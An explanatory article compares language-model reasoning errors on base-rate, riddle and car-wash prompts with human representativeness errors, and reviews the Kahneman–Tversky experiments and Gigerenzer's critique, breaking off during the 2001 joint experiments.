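# Do Language Models Make Representativeness Errors? Typical Associations, Given Facts and the Human Comparison

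## What are association-over-context errors?

A language model makes an association-over-context error when its answer follows what usually goes together in text and goes against what the prompt states or implies. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. The prompt is the text a user gives the model.

In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) gave six models a short description of a professor named Jason, who enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles and does not enjoy writing. They told the models that the description was drawn at random from 100 descriptions, 75 of computer scientists and 25 of humanities professors. OpenAI's GPT-4o put the probability that Jason was a computer scientist at 0.78. When Li and Rui swapped the numbers, so that only 25 of the 100 were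 computer scientists, its estimate was 0.74.

The other example is a riddle in which a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the day he leaves to Monday, which leaves nothing to solve, since Monday comes three days after Friday. An answer that still mentions a horse called Friday fits the well-known riddle but not the edited one. Across 30 riddles edited this way, nine models gave a trick answer about half the time.

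People make mistakes that look much like the one about Jason. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1973) argued that people predict by representativeness, meaning that they judge how probable something is by how well it resembles a typical member of a category. Li and Rui modelled their prompt on an experiment from that article, which used engineers and lawyers instead of professors. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has disputed both the evidence for this account and the explanation. We therefore need to find out whether language models make the human error at all, and whether it is the same error or only looks similar.

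### Three kinds of error

The error in the Jason case is to favour a stereotype over statistics. The description is evidence, because a professor who codes for pleasure is probably more likely to work in computer science, but it gets nearly all the weight and the stated numbers get almost none. The conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" more probable than A alone, is also an association-over-context error. People commit it when they read about a politically active woman named Linda and rank "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller". The prompt contains no statistic, but it does imply that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers. Current systems still make this mistake on some wordings. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested a specialised decision model that was right in all 500 answers to the original question and wrong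 in all 500 answers to an edited version.

In the cowboy example, familiar text overrides a stated fact. The riddle is associated with a published puzzle and its solution, but that association has no value as evidence because the word "Monday" alone determines the answer. This also happens outside riddles. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested three leading models on edited puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. Some of the models' answers could not follow from the edited text. The models may have reproduced the published solution, filled the gap with patterns from widely used languages, or done some of both; the paper does not determine which. Even a label as narrow as "familiar text over stated fact" can therefore cover more than one cause.

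In the remaining kind of error, a striking cue overrides an unstated requirement. When a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, most language models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study questions of this form in *The Model Says Walk*. The question mentions the short distance, but the reader has to supply the requirement.

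Distinguishing these errors matters because a fix for one may do nothing for another. A user can add a sentence to the car-wash question about where the car needs to be, but the cowboy prompt already includes the relevant fact. The errors also differ in how much they depend on memory for published text. Such memory explains nearly all of the error on an altered riddle, whereas no model could have stored an answer to Jason's description, because Li and Rui wrote it themselves. A prompt that tests practical inference can also become a familiar text within months. The car-wash question spread across social media in February 2026, and Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained since then may have seen it along with its answer.

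### How a language model produces an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. At each position the training procedure looks at the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to make that token more probable. The size of the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned:

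penalty = −log P(next token | all the text before it)

The negative natural logarithm of a token's probability is about 0.7 when the probability is 0.5 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Researchers who compare models with people call this quantity surprisal, and many use it to predict how long human readers linger on a word, as Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*.

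Next-word training could produce the cowboy error. If a riddle appears on thousands of web pages with the same solution below it, that solution becomes very probable after the riddle's opening words. But training also rewards using any earlier word that improves the prediction, including "Monday", so the error isn't inevitable.

Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller and more selective material. In instruction tuning, this material is requests paired with good answers, and only the answer's tokens count towards the penalty. In a later stage, people choose the better of two answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score the chosen one higher. They then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Li and Rui suspect that training on these preferences encourages judgment by resemblance.

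To answer a prompt, the system draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; at zero, the system always takes the most probable token. At ordinary settings, the same prompt can yield different answers, so a single reply is weak evidence. Fascendini and colleagues collected ten replies per riddle from each model. Li and Rui repeated every question until they were 99 percent confident that the average was close to the model's long-run average.

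Researchers can also skip the drawing and read off the probabilities, usually as logarithms (log-probabilities). Li, Zhang and colleagues ended each car-wash prompt with a fixed marker for the final answer and computed

score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A score of zero means an even balance, and a score of 2.2 means odds of about 9:1 for walking. If an extra sentence in the prompt cut those odds to 3:2, the score would reveal the change, but a researcher who recorded only the most probable answer would miss it, because that answer would still be "walk". The drawback is that the makers of most leading commercial models do not release the scores.

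GPT-4o wrote the 0.78 in the Jason case as text when asked for a probability, and a written figure need not match the probabilities with which the model chooses its words. Li and Rui tried to check this by having models complete a sentence that began "Jason is one of the". They report consistent behaviour, which is somewhat reassuring but does not make the two measures interchangeable.

A model can answer at once or write out intermediate reasoning first, as many recent models do by default or when the user chooses. Each sentence of reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so writing out a calculation can change the answer. The written reasoning may still not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Shah and colleagues cite research in which the reasoning justified an answer that was already settled, or left out the factor that had decided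 it. Whether a model reasons first matters a good deal for the cowboy result, because Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without any extended reasoning mode.

### The two rules of probability

Errors of stereotype over statistic count as errors because they break rules of probability, and two rules do nearly all the work.

The conjunction rule holds that P(A and B) can never exceed P(A), because every case of "A and B" is also a case of A. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call it perhaps the "simplest and the most basic qualitative law of probability". Suppose that 100 imagined women all fit the description of Linda, and that 5 of them are bank tellers and 80 are active feminists. The women who are both must be among the 5 tellers, so there can be at most 5 of them. Even if all 100 women were feminists, the number of feminist tellers would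 only equal the number of tellers. The rule holds whether or not the two traits tend to go together.

Adding a detail that fits a person can make a description resemble them more. "Bank teller" is a poor match for Linda, and "bank teller and feminist" is a better one because "feminist" fits her. But the added detail can only shrink the group of people described or leave it the same size. Someone who judges probability by resemblance will therefore sometimes rank the less likely description as more likely.

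Bayes's rule governs how a description should change a judgment that starts from a base rate, which is how common a category is before anything is known about the individual. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. Seventy-five computer scientists and 25 humanities professors make prior odds of 3 to 1. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × diagnostic strength of the evidence

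where the diagnostic strength is the probability of such a description for a computer scientist, divided by its probability for a humanities professor. Suppose Jason's description would fit 40 percent of the computer scientists and 10 percent of the others. Its strength is then 4, the posterior odds are 12 to 1, and the probability is 0.92. With only 25 computer scientists, the prior odds are 1 to 3, the posterior odds are 4 to 3, and the probability falls to 0.57.

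The figure of 4 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Kahneman and Tversky avoided needing it by giving different groups of people the same description with opposite base rates. Dividing one set of posterior odds by the other cancels the diagnostic strength. Whatever the description, the ratio should be 5.44 for their mixtures of 70 to 30 and 30 to 70, and 9 for Li and Rui's mixtures of 75 to 25 and 25 to 75.

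GPT-4o's two answers give a ratio of 1.25 and contradict each other. If 0.78 was right for the sample with 75 computer scientists, the description carried almost no information (a strength of about 1.2), and the answer for the other sample should have been 0.28. If 0.74 was right for the sample with 25, the description was strong evidence (about 8.5), and the other answer should have been 0.96. GPT-4o gave the base rate less weight than Bayes's rule requires, which is called base-rate neglect.

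A small gap between two answers doesn't always indicate neglect. With a description of strength 1,000, the correct probabilities would both exceed 0.99, so a model that rounded to two decimal places could correctly give nearly the same figure twice. The test is informative for Jason because 0.78 and 0.74 are well below 1.

Neither rule has much to do with the cowboy or car wash examples, where the right answer depends on what the words mean or what a person has to do to get a car clean. Representativeness, as psychologists use the term, is a theory of how people judge probability, so it applies directly to the stereotype errors and only by analogy to the other two kinds.

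### Same answer, same process

Language models and people may give similar wrong answers for different reasons, and calling both errors "representativeness" doesn't show that they have the same cause. The cause matters because psychologists have studied human judgment for five decades and have both theories of its errors and ways to reduce them, such as restating a percentage as a count of people. If models make these errors for the same reasons people do, there is reason to expect the theories and remedies to carry over. Otherwise, a human remedy might still work on a model, but someone would have to test it from scratch, and its success would not be evidence for the human theory.

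It is easy to show that a model and a person give similar answers, but this is weak evidence that they reach them by similar processes. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) uses an example from the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin. Two clocks look identical from the outside, but one is digital inside and the other is analogue. Somebody who has opened only the digital one would be wrong to conclude that the other works the same way. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that experiments comparing models with people always rest on an assumption about which model output corresponds to which human measure, and that a close fit under one assumption can vanish under another.

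According to one theory of human choice, people buy an expensive jar of jam when the setting makes it look like a treat because they then care more about quality relative to price. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium product, with cues that suggested either a treat or a routine purchase. All 12 chose the premium product more often under the treat cues, on average more than twice as often, as the theory predicts for people. The study then varied price and quality separately, in the ten models that allowed the measurement, to test whether the cues had changed how much each mattered. The model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue. Anyone who had looked only at the purchases would have missed this and reported a match with the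 theory. Because the models were compared with a theory and not with shoppers who faced the same questions, the result counts against that mechanism in models but leaves others open.

Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. In the riddle study, people and models had almost the same overall accuracy (65.8 and 67.9 percent), but people did worse on the genuine riddles and models did worse on the edited ones.

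## What did experiments on people show about representativeness?

Kahneman and Tversky claimed that people answer questions about probability by judging resemblance. Testing this claim requires measuring resemblance separately, so in most of the experiments one group judged how well each outcome fitted a description and another group judged how probable each outcome was. The researchers then compared the two sets of answers.

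Typical things are often common too, and if they always were, the comparison would prove little. But Tversky and Kahneman found clear exceptions. They asked 105 Stanford students whether it was more representative of a female student there to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds or to weigh more than 135 pounds, and 68 percent chose the narrow range. They asked 102 other students which group contained more women, and 78 percent chose the women over 135 pounds. Similarly, 65 percent of the first group thought it more representative of a Hollywood actress to have divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic, while 83 percent of the second group thought that more actresses voted Democratic. People can evidently tell the typical from the common when a question asks about one or the other, but they tend to confuse the two when it asks about probability.

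### Birth orders and hospitals

The earliest of these experiments were about chance events. Kahneman and Tversky proposed in *Subjective Probability* (1972) that people judge a sample more probable the more it resembles the population it comes from and the more it shows the obvious features of the process that produced it.

One problem described a survey of all the families with six children in a city. In 72 of them, the boys (B) and girls (G) were born in the order GBGBBG. Participants estimated how many families had the order BGBBBB. The best estimate is also 72, because every exact order of six births has the same probability, 1 in 64 if boys and girls are equally common. According to *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning*, which reprints the problem, 75 of the 92 participants judged the order with five boys to be less likely. A similar number judged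 GBBGBG more likely than BBBGGG.

People could have given the first answer because they overlooked the word "exact" and compared only the numbers of boys and girls. Five boys and one girl are indeed rarer than three of each, since they can occur in only 6 orders, compared with 20 for three of each. That misreading can't explain the second answer, because both of those orders contain three boys and three girls, and BBBGGG seems less likely only because it looks too tidy to be chance.

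How closely a sample resembles its population does not depend on the sample's size. People who judge by resemblance should therefore pay little attention to sample size, and Kahneman and Tversky reported that it had little or no effect on their participants' judgments. The best-known problem of this type, which *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* gives in full, concerns two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. The task is to say which hospital records more days in a year on which over 60 percent of the babies are boys. The correct answer is the smaller one. If boys and girls are equally likely, the chance of such a day is about 15 percent with 15 births and about 7 percent with 45, or roughly 55 days a year against 25. A day with 60 percent boys resembles the population equally well in either hospital, so resemblance gives no reason to choose between them.

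*How do students reason about statistical sampling with computer simulations*, a review of research on learning statistics, reports that people correctly believe that large samples usually give more accurate estimates than small ones. But they fail to apply this principle to some problems.

### Personality sketches and base rates

In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky turned to judgments about individuals, using a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W., who is intelligent but not very creative, likes neat and orderly systems, makes corny puns and has little sympathy for other people. One group of 69 people never saw the sketch and estimated what percentage of American graduate students were in each of nine fields. A second group of 65 ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A third group of 114 psychology graduate students ranked the fields by how likely Tom was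 to be studying each.

The likelihood rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the similarity rankings and −0.65 with the estimated sizes of the fields. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises.) The second correlation is negative because Tom resembles a student of computer science or engineering, which the first group put at only 7 and 9 percent of graduate students, and is a poor match for humanities and education, at 20 percent. It does not mean that people think a field is more likely because it is small. Both correlations are between group averages, so they don't show how much individuals disagreed.

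More than 95 percent of the psychology students thought that Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the estimated sizes of the fields gave odds of about 3 to 1 the other way. This alone breaks no rule of probability, because the ranking would be justified if such a description were more than three times as common among computer scientists. The argument for an error is that the students relied on the sketch despite thinking it was weak evidence. They knew that it came from projective tests, in which a psychologist interprets a person's responses to ambiguous material such as inkblots, and they guessed that predictions from these tests would pick the right field only 23 percent of the time.

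Kahneman and Tversky then varied how much people trusted the evidence. They gave participants sketches of five ninth-grade boys and told 55 of them that students like themselves predicted correctly from such sketches in about 55 percent of cases. They told another 50 that the figure was 27 percent. The second group was less confident, giving its first choices an average probability of 0.56 instead of 0.70, but its rankings were not significantly closer to the base rates. Across both groups, the correlation between judged likelihood and base rate ranged from −0.35 to 0.62 for the five boys. It was 0.74 for a man called Don, described only as a first-year graduate student, which showed that people knew the base rates and used them when they had no other information.

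*Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment* describes the same split between probability and confidence, reviewing evidence that people take base rates and sample size into account when they judge how confident to be, even where these have too little influence on their probability judgments. It also argues that neglecting such facts is different from judging by resemblance. This seems logically right, since someone could rely on resemblance and still correct for the base rate, or ignore the base rate while judging by something other than resemblance. Finding base-rate neglect in an experiment therefore isn't enough to show that people judged by representativeness.

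One weakness of the Tom W. study is that we don't know how strong the sketch is as evidence. The experiment with engineers and lawyers avoids this problem by reversing the base rates. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone judged five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100. One was of Jack, a careful and conservative man of 45 who spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants could earn a bonus if their estimates came close to those of an expert panel.

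On average, participants put the probability that the person was an engineer at 50 percent when the group had 30 engineers and 55 percent when it had 70. By Bayes's rule, a description that warrants 50 percent in the first case warrants 84 percent in the second. When participants judged someone drawn at random with no description, they correctly answered 30 and 70 percent. Another description was designed to give no clue to the man's profession. It described Dick as 30, married, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. The median estimate for Dick was 50 percent in both cases, so even an uninformative description led participants to ignore base rates they had used correctly without one.

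### Linda and the added detail

Base-rate problems require people to combine two pieces of evidence, which is hard to do in one's head, but applying the conjunction rule requires no arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman tested it in 1983 with a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her, including "bank teller", "active in the feminist movement" and a statement combining both.

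Before asking about probability, Tversky and Kahneman had 88 students rank the statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each class. Eighty-five percent ranked her as more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and more like a feminist than either. This ranking is reasonable as a judgment of resemblance.

The probability test came in two versions. In the between-subjects version, some people saw a list that included the combination and others saw a list with its two parts, so an inconsistency could show up only across groups. In the within-subjects version, everyone saw all three statements. Tversky and Kahneman expected even people without statistical training to notice the overlap in the second version and correct themselves, but most did not. On a scale where 1 was the most probable, undergraduates with no background in statistics gave "feminist bank teller" an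 average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" an average rank of 4.4 in both versions. Of the 88 who saw all the statements, 89 percent broke the conjunction rule. So did 85 percent of 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics. The correlation between the average rankings by probability and by resemblance was 0.98.

Expertise in the subject did not help either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 practising physicians short case histories, including one of a woman with a blood clot in the lung after a gallbladder operation. The physicians ranked possible symptoms by how likely the patient was to have them. For this woman, the list included partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such a patient, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, which is typical. Across five cases, an average of 91 percent ranked the pair above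 the unusual symptom alone. The instructions stated that a patient could have several of the symptoms, and 60 of the 62 physicians who answered a question about it confirmed that they had read the list that way, so they probably did not take "partial paralysis" to mean paralysis and nothing else.

The error depends on the sketch of Linda. When Tversky and Kahneman described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the feminist bank teller below both the bank teller and the feminist. The error also requires the parts of the combination to be compatible. In a companion problem about Bill, a dull man who was good at mathematics, participants thought he was likely to be bored by music, but they judged "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either part.

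An added detail can also make a combination seem more plausible by fitting the other detail in it rather than the description of the person. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 undergraduates about a Mr. F., drawn at random from a health survey of men. Fifty-eight percent thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers applied the detail about age to an unrelated Mr. G. instead, so that it was no longer linked to the heart attack, the share fell to 29 percent. Their notion of representativeness therefore includes beliefs about causes as well as similarity to a stereotype.

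### Wordings that reduce the error

Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey the rule. The table shows the results for the Linda question and for a version of the heart-attack question in which people estimated how many men in the survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one.

| Question | People | Share who broke the rule |
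|---|---:|---:|
| Linda: which of two statements is more probable? | 142 | 85% |
| Linda: rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Linda: "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Linda: choose a statement to bet on for $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Linda: ratings by graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |
| Heart attacks: "What percentage of the men?" | 147 | 65% |
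| The same, after estimating the percentage over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Heart attacks: "How many of the 100 participants?" | 117 | 25% |
| The same, after estimating the number over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Someone who has to choose between "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. The rating scale was a check on this misunderstanding. It gives people less reason to read the statement that way, because it makes sense to rate both statements even if one includes the other. The error hardly changed when people used the scale.

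Much smaller changes reduced the error on the heart-attack question. Asking for a number of people instead of a percentage cut the share who made the error from 65 to 25 percent. This result became important in the dispute with Gigerenzer. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people see more easily that one group contains another when they think of concrete individuals than when they think of properties. The comparison with Linda is loose, though, because the problems differ in content and the Linda questions in the table did not ask for counts.

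Explaining the conjunction rule had mixed success. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments about Linda, one based on the rule and one on resemblance, and 65 percent found the resemblance argument more convincing. When they showed 88 students a similar pair of arguments for a problem about a die, 76 percent picked the correct one.

In one experiment, participants chose between sequences of green (G) and red (R) rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The die would be rolled 20 times, and they would win $25 if their sequence appeared. RGRRR is a better bet than GRGRRR because the longer sequence contains it, so it appears whenever the longer one does. But the longer sequence has a larger share of greens, which makes it more like the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence. The question did not contain the word "probability",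 so their choice cannot be explained by an unusual understanding of that word, as critics have suggested for the Linda problem.

### Availability and attribute substitution

People can also break the conjunction rule because of availability, the shortcut of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) distinguished it from representativeness, in which a person compares the features of an event with those of whatever produced it. In their 1983 article, they tested availability by asking students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was only 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. This error comes from ease of recall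 rather than a stereotype. In 60 seconds, students could list an average of 6.4 words of the "ing" kind, but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter.

The distinction between availability and representativeness helps sort the errors of language models. When a model still mentions a horse called Friday after someone has edited the riddle, it is giving an answer that was frequent in its training text, which is closer to availability. The Jason question is a better candidate for representativeness because it depends on how well a new description fits a type.

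Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, explained such shortcuts as cases of attribute substitution, in which a person who faces a hard question answers an easier one instead, usually without noticing. Someone asked how probable it is that Tom W. studies computer science might instead judge how much he resembles a computer scientist. This would explain why separate groups gave nearly identical rankings for likelihood and similarity, since both groups would have been judging similarity. In the availability experiment, the easier question is how readily examples come to mind.

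Attribute substitution also allows for correction, because a person who notices that they have answered an easier question can replace the answer. This fits the effects of statistical training that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983. Doctoral students were as inconsistent as everyone else when they ranked eight statements, but trained graduate students did much better when they rated just the two that mattered. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that training had helped people recognise when the rule was decisive, without changing their intuitions. The evidence for substitution is still indirect, because a high correlation shows only that two questions receive matching answers, and some other process could produce the match.

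### Replications

Psychologists recently repeated nine problems from the 1972 article with 623 online participants, following a plan they had registered in advance, and reproduced eight of the nine results.

For the conjunction rule, Cheng, Fong and colleagues ran a 1,032-person replication of a 2001 study in which Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, had tried to settle their differences. The replication used two personality sketches, and the effect appeared for Linda but not for a man called James. The size of the human error therefore depends on the sketch, and a result from Linda alone is a poor guide to how often people make it. Tversky and Kahneman had warned that they built their problems to produce errors and that the results did not measure how common such errors are.

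The result for base rates is less settled. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, gave 2,058 people in the United States a long series of surveys that included versions of the Linda and engineer–lawyer problems. They reproduced the Linda effect in a comparison between groups. In the engineer–lawyer problem, people's judgments did depend on whether the sample contained 30 engineers or 70. Both results held when the same people answered again at least two weeks later.

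They list the base-rate result as a failure to replicate because they took the original finding to be that base rates have no effect. That is somewhat stronger than what Kahneman and Tversky found, since the gap between 50 and 55 percent in 1973 was small but statistically significant. Going from 50 to 55 percent multiplies the odds by 1.2. The multiplier would be 1 if people ignored the base rate completely and 5.44 if they followed Bayes's rule. People can therefore respond to the base rate and still give it far too little weight, as they did in 1973. Each participant also judged one description in the newer study, compared with five in the original.

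### Four signatures of the human effect

If language models make the same error as people, they should choose the feminist bank teller and also show other patterns found in the human results. Four of these patterns can be tested on a model.

1. Judgments of probability track similarity. Rankings by resemblance, from people who never considered probability, predict the likelihood rankings almost perfectly. A test on models has to include cases in which the typical outcome is the rarer one, because otherwise a model that knows what is common would pass as well.

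2. Base rates count for too little, but they do count. With samples of 30 and 70 engineers, the odds should differ by a factor between 1 and 5.44. A model that gave the same answer for both samples would be neglecting the base rate more completely than people do on average.

3. Conjunction errors become more common as the added detail fits better. The human evidence for this consists mainly of contrasts, such as Linda with and without her sketch, and not of a graded series. It is still enough to separate the human pattern from that of a model that prefers the longer statement whether or not the detail fits.

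4. Changes of wording and format reduce the errors. In the heart-attack question, asking for counts and for the size of the older group cut the error from 65 to 11 percent. The changes that help people make it easier to see that one group contains the other, so a model whose errors responded only to unrelated changes, such as a new name for Linda, would not match.

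## What did Gigerenzer object to, and how was he answered?

Gigerenzer accepted that people gave most of the answers Kahneman and Tversky had collected, but he denied that the answers were errors or that representativeness explained them. He made this case in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991). Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), and Gigerenzer answered them in the same journal issue with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996). The exchange was bad-tempered, and each side accused the other of attacking views it did not hold. Gigerenzer raised four objections, and some have held up better than others.

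### Does probability theory apply to Linda?

On the frequentist view, a probability is the share of cases in a long series in which something happens. A frequentist can ask how many women of a certain kind work as bank tellers, but not how probable it is that Linda does. Gigerenzer concluded that people who choose "feminist bank teller" do not violate probability theory as frequentists, the dominant school of statisticians, understand it. He granted that they do violate Bayesian theory, which treats probability as a degree of belief and so covers single events.

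Kahneman and Tversky replied that the conjunction rule rests on logic and needs no numbers. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, then she is a bank teller. Most people would also agree that a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, even though that statement is about a single event. And however probability is defined, a bet that Linda is a feminist bank teller can never do better than a bet that she is a bank teller.

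Gigerenzer answered that a sensible person might say a dying patient is more likely to die within a week than within a year, taking "within a year" to mean the rest of the year after that week. That may be true of how people read questions, but it doesn't show that single events have no probabilities. The frequentist objection fails for the Linda problem.

The objection about norms is stronger against the work on base rates. Applying Bayes's rule requires assumptions about the situation, and Gigerenzer used two examples to show how much they matter. In the first, a car buyer who knows that several hundred Volvos have lasted well should hardly care that a neighbour's Volvo broke down yesterday. In the second, a parent in the jungle knows that in 100 years a crocodile has eaten one child in the river, while a dozen children have died falling from trees. Yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's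 child. The arithmetic is the same in both examples, because one new case is added to a long record, but the parent should keep their own child out of the river because crocodiles may have moved in.

The engineer–lawyer problem assumes that the descriptions were drawn at random. Kahneman and Tversky told participants this, but they had made the descriptions up. Gigerenzer and two colleagues had participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, and he reported that base-rate neglect disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky found in the same data that judgments of all six informative descriptions still departed from Bayes's rule toward resemblance, by 6.6 to 15.5 percent.

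Gigerenzer also noticed that results for Dick, the man whose description contains no clue to his profession, varied with how the studies presented him. When people judged Dick first, their estimates for samples with 30 and 70 engineers differed by 24 to 37 points, close to the 40 points that an uninformative description warrants. The difference was near zero only in studies that presented Dick among five or six descriptions. People seem to ignore base rates for a useless description mainly after useful ones have led them to judge by description, which representativeness alone does not predict.

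*Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* interprets his objection as a moderate one, that researchers assumed norms for single events without arguing for them. This moderate objection still holds for base rates, where the size of the error depends on what participants believed about the sampling. Kahneman and Tversky summarized the later evidence as showing that people generally give stated base rates too little weight but do not ignore them.

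### What does "probable" mean?

The second objection is that participants may answer a different question from the one the experimenter meant. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant. An experimenter who describes Linda at length seems to want an answer that uses the description, but the conjunction rule gives the answer without it. A cooperative reader may therefore take "probable" to mean "plausible" or "credible", which are ordinary senses of the word, and ranking the feminist bank teller higher then breaks no rule.

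To find out how people read the word "probability", they gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain the word to an imaginary participant who spoke limited German. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Of the 15 who broke the rule, 12 gave no mathematical paraphrase.

At most 7 of the 32 other paraphrases had to do with similarity, which Hertwig and Gigerenzer counted as evidence against representativeness. This test is weak because people who substitute an easier question without noticing, as Kahneman and Frederick later proposed they do, can't be expected to report the substitution when asked what a word means.

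Their second experiment tried to change how students read the question. Some students in Salzburg first rated how good an example of each category Linda was, which gave the description a use, and then ranked the statements by probability. The share who broke the rule fell from 88 to 59 percent, and among students who thought aloud it fell from 82 to 27 percent. The experimenters could not explain why thinking aloud made the drop larger. The recordings also show that some students reached the correct ranking through a stereotype. Of the 16 students in the thinking-aloud group who correctly ranked the combination last, 5 mentioned that one class includes the other, while another 7 reasoned that nobody could be both a bank teller and a feminist.

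The main reply to this objection is the bet on rolls of a die, in which most people chose the longer sequence although the question did not contain the word "probability". Hertwig and Gigerenzer answered that participants may have thought they were betting on the numbers of greens and reds, regardless of order. That would make the popular choice the best one, with a probability of 0.082 against 0.041 for the shorter sequence. But this interpretation is strained, because under the instructions participants would win money if their chosen sequence appeared on successive rolls.

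Kahneman and Tversky had stronger evidence from a version of the Linda problem that asks participants to choose a bet and doesn't use the word "probable". Fewer participants made the error in this version, so the word plausibly accounts for part of the Linda effect, but more than half still chose the worse bet.

### Do the errors disappear when people count?

Gigerenzer's best-known claim is that people make fewer errors when questions ask how many people fit a description. His main evidence on Linda came from the psychologist Klaus Fiedler, who in 1988 asked how many of 100 women like her were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. In that version, 22 percent of participants broke the rule, compared with 91 percent of those who ranked the statements by probability. Tversky and Kahneman had already found the same effect with their heart-attack question, so the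 two sides agreed that it exists but disagreed about the reason for it.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that this is because "how many" can only have a mathematical meaning. When they asked 20 students to paraphrase "frequency" instead of "probability", 54 of 55 answers were about numbers, and none of the students broke the conjunction rule. Another experiment separated the effect of the question's wording from that of the surrounding description. When the problem described 200 women, said that Linda had been picked from them at random, and asked for probabilities, 67 percent of participants broke the rule. When it asked how many of the women were bank tellers, 13 percent did, and leaving out the number 200 raised this only to 16 percent.

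Kahneman and Tversky thought counting helps because it lets people see that one group is inside another, which they can do only if they consider both groups. They told three groups of Stanford students that 1,000 women fit Linda's description. Of the 36 students who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers, 64 percent obeyed the rule. The other two groups each estimated only one of the numbers. Their median answers were 13–20 for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers, so counting did not remove the effect when students could not compare the two.

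Gigerenzer objected that nobody in those two groups had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to rejecting a drug trial because no single patient had taken both drugs. The comparison seems fair. A difference between randomly assigned groups shows that the added detail raised the estimates, which any theory of these judgments has to explain, even though it doesn't show that any individual made an error.

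### The joint experiments of 2001

Ralph Hertwig then questioned how students had read the word "and". In "We invited friends and colleagues", it includes people who are only one or the other. If some students read "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way, their larger estimates were correct. Hertwig repeated the comparison in Munich, asking for estimates out of 1,000 women. The averages were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists" and only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Nearly a third of those who saw the "and" version asked the experimenter which meaning was intended.

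Kahneman and Hertwig agreed to test their disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description. Each participant judged either bank tellers or one wording of the combination, never both. Kahneman and Hertwig both expected no effect for "bank tellers who are feminists". They disagreed about "bank tellers and are feminists", which Hertwig proposed because it rules out the wider reading of "and". Hertwig predicted that the effect would disappear with this wording, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

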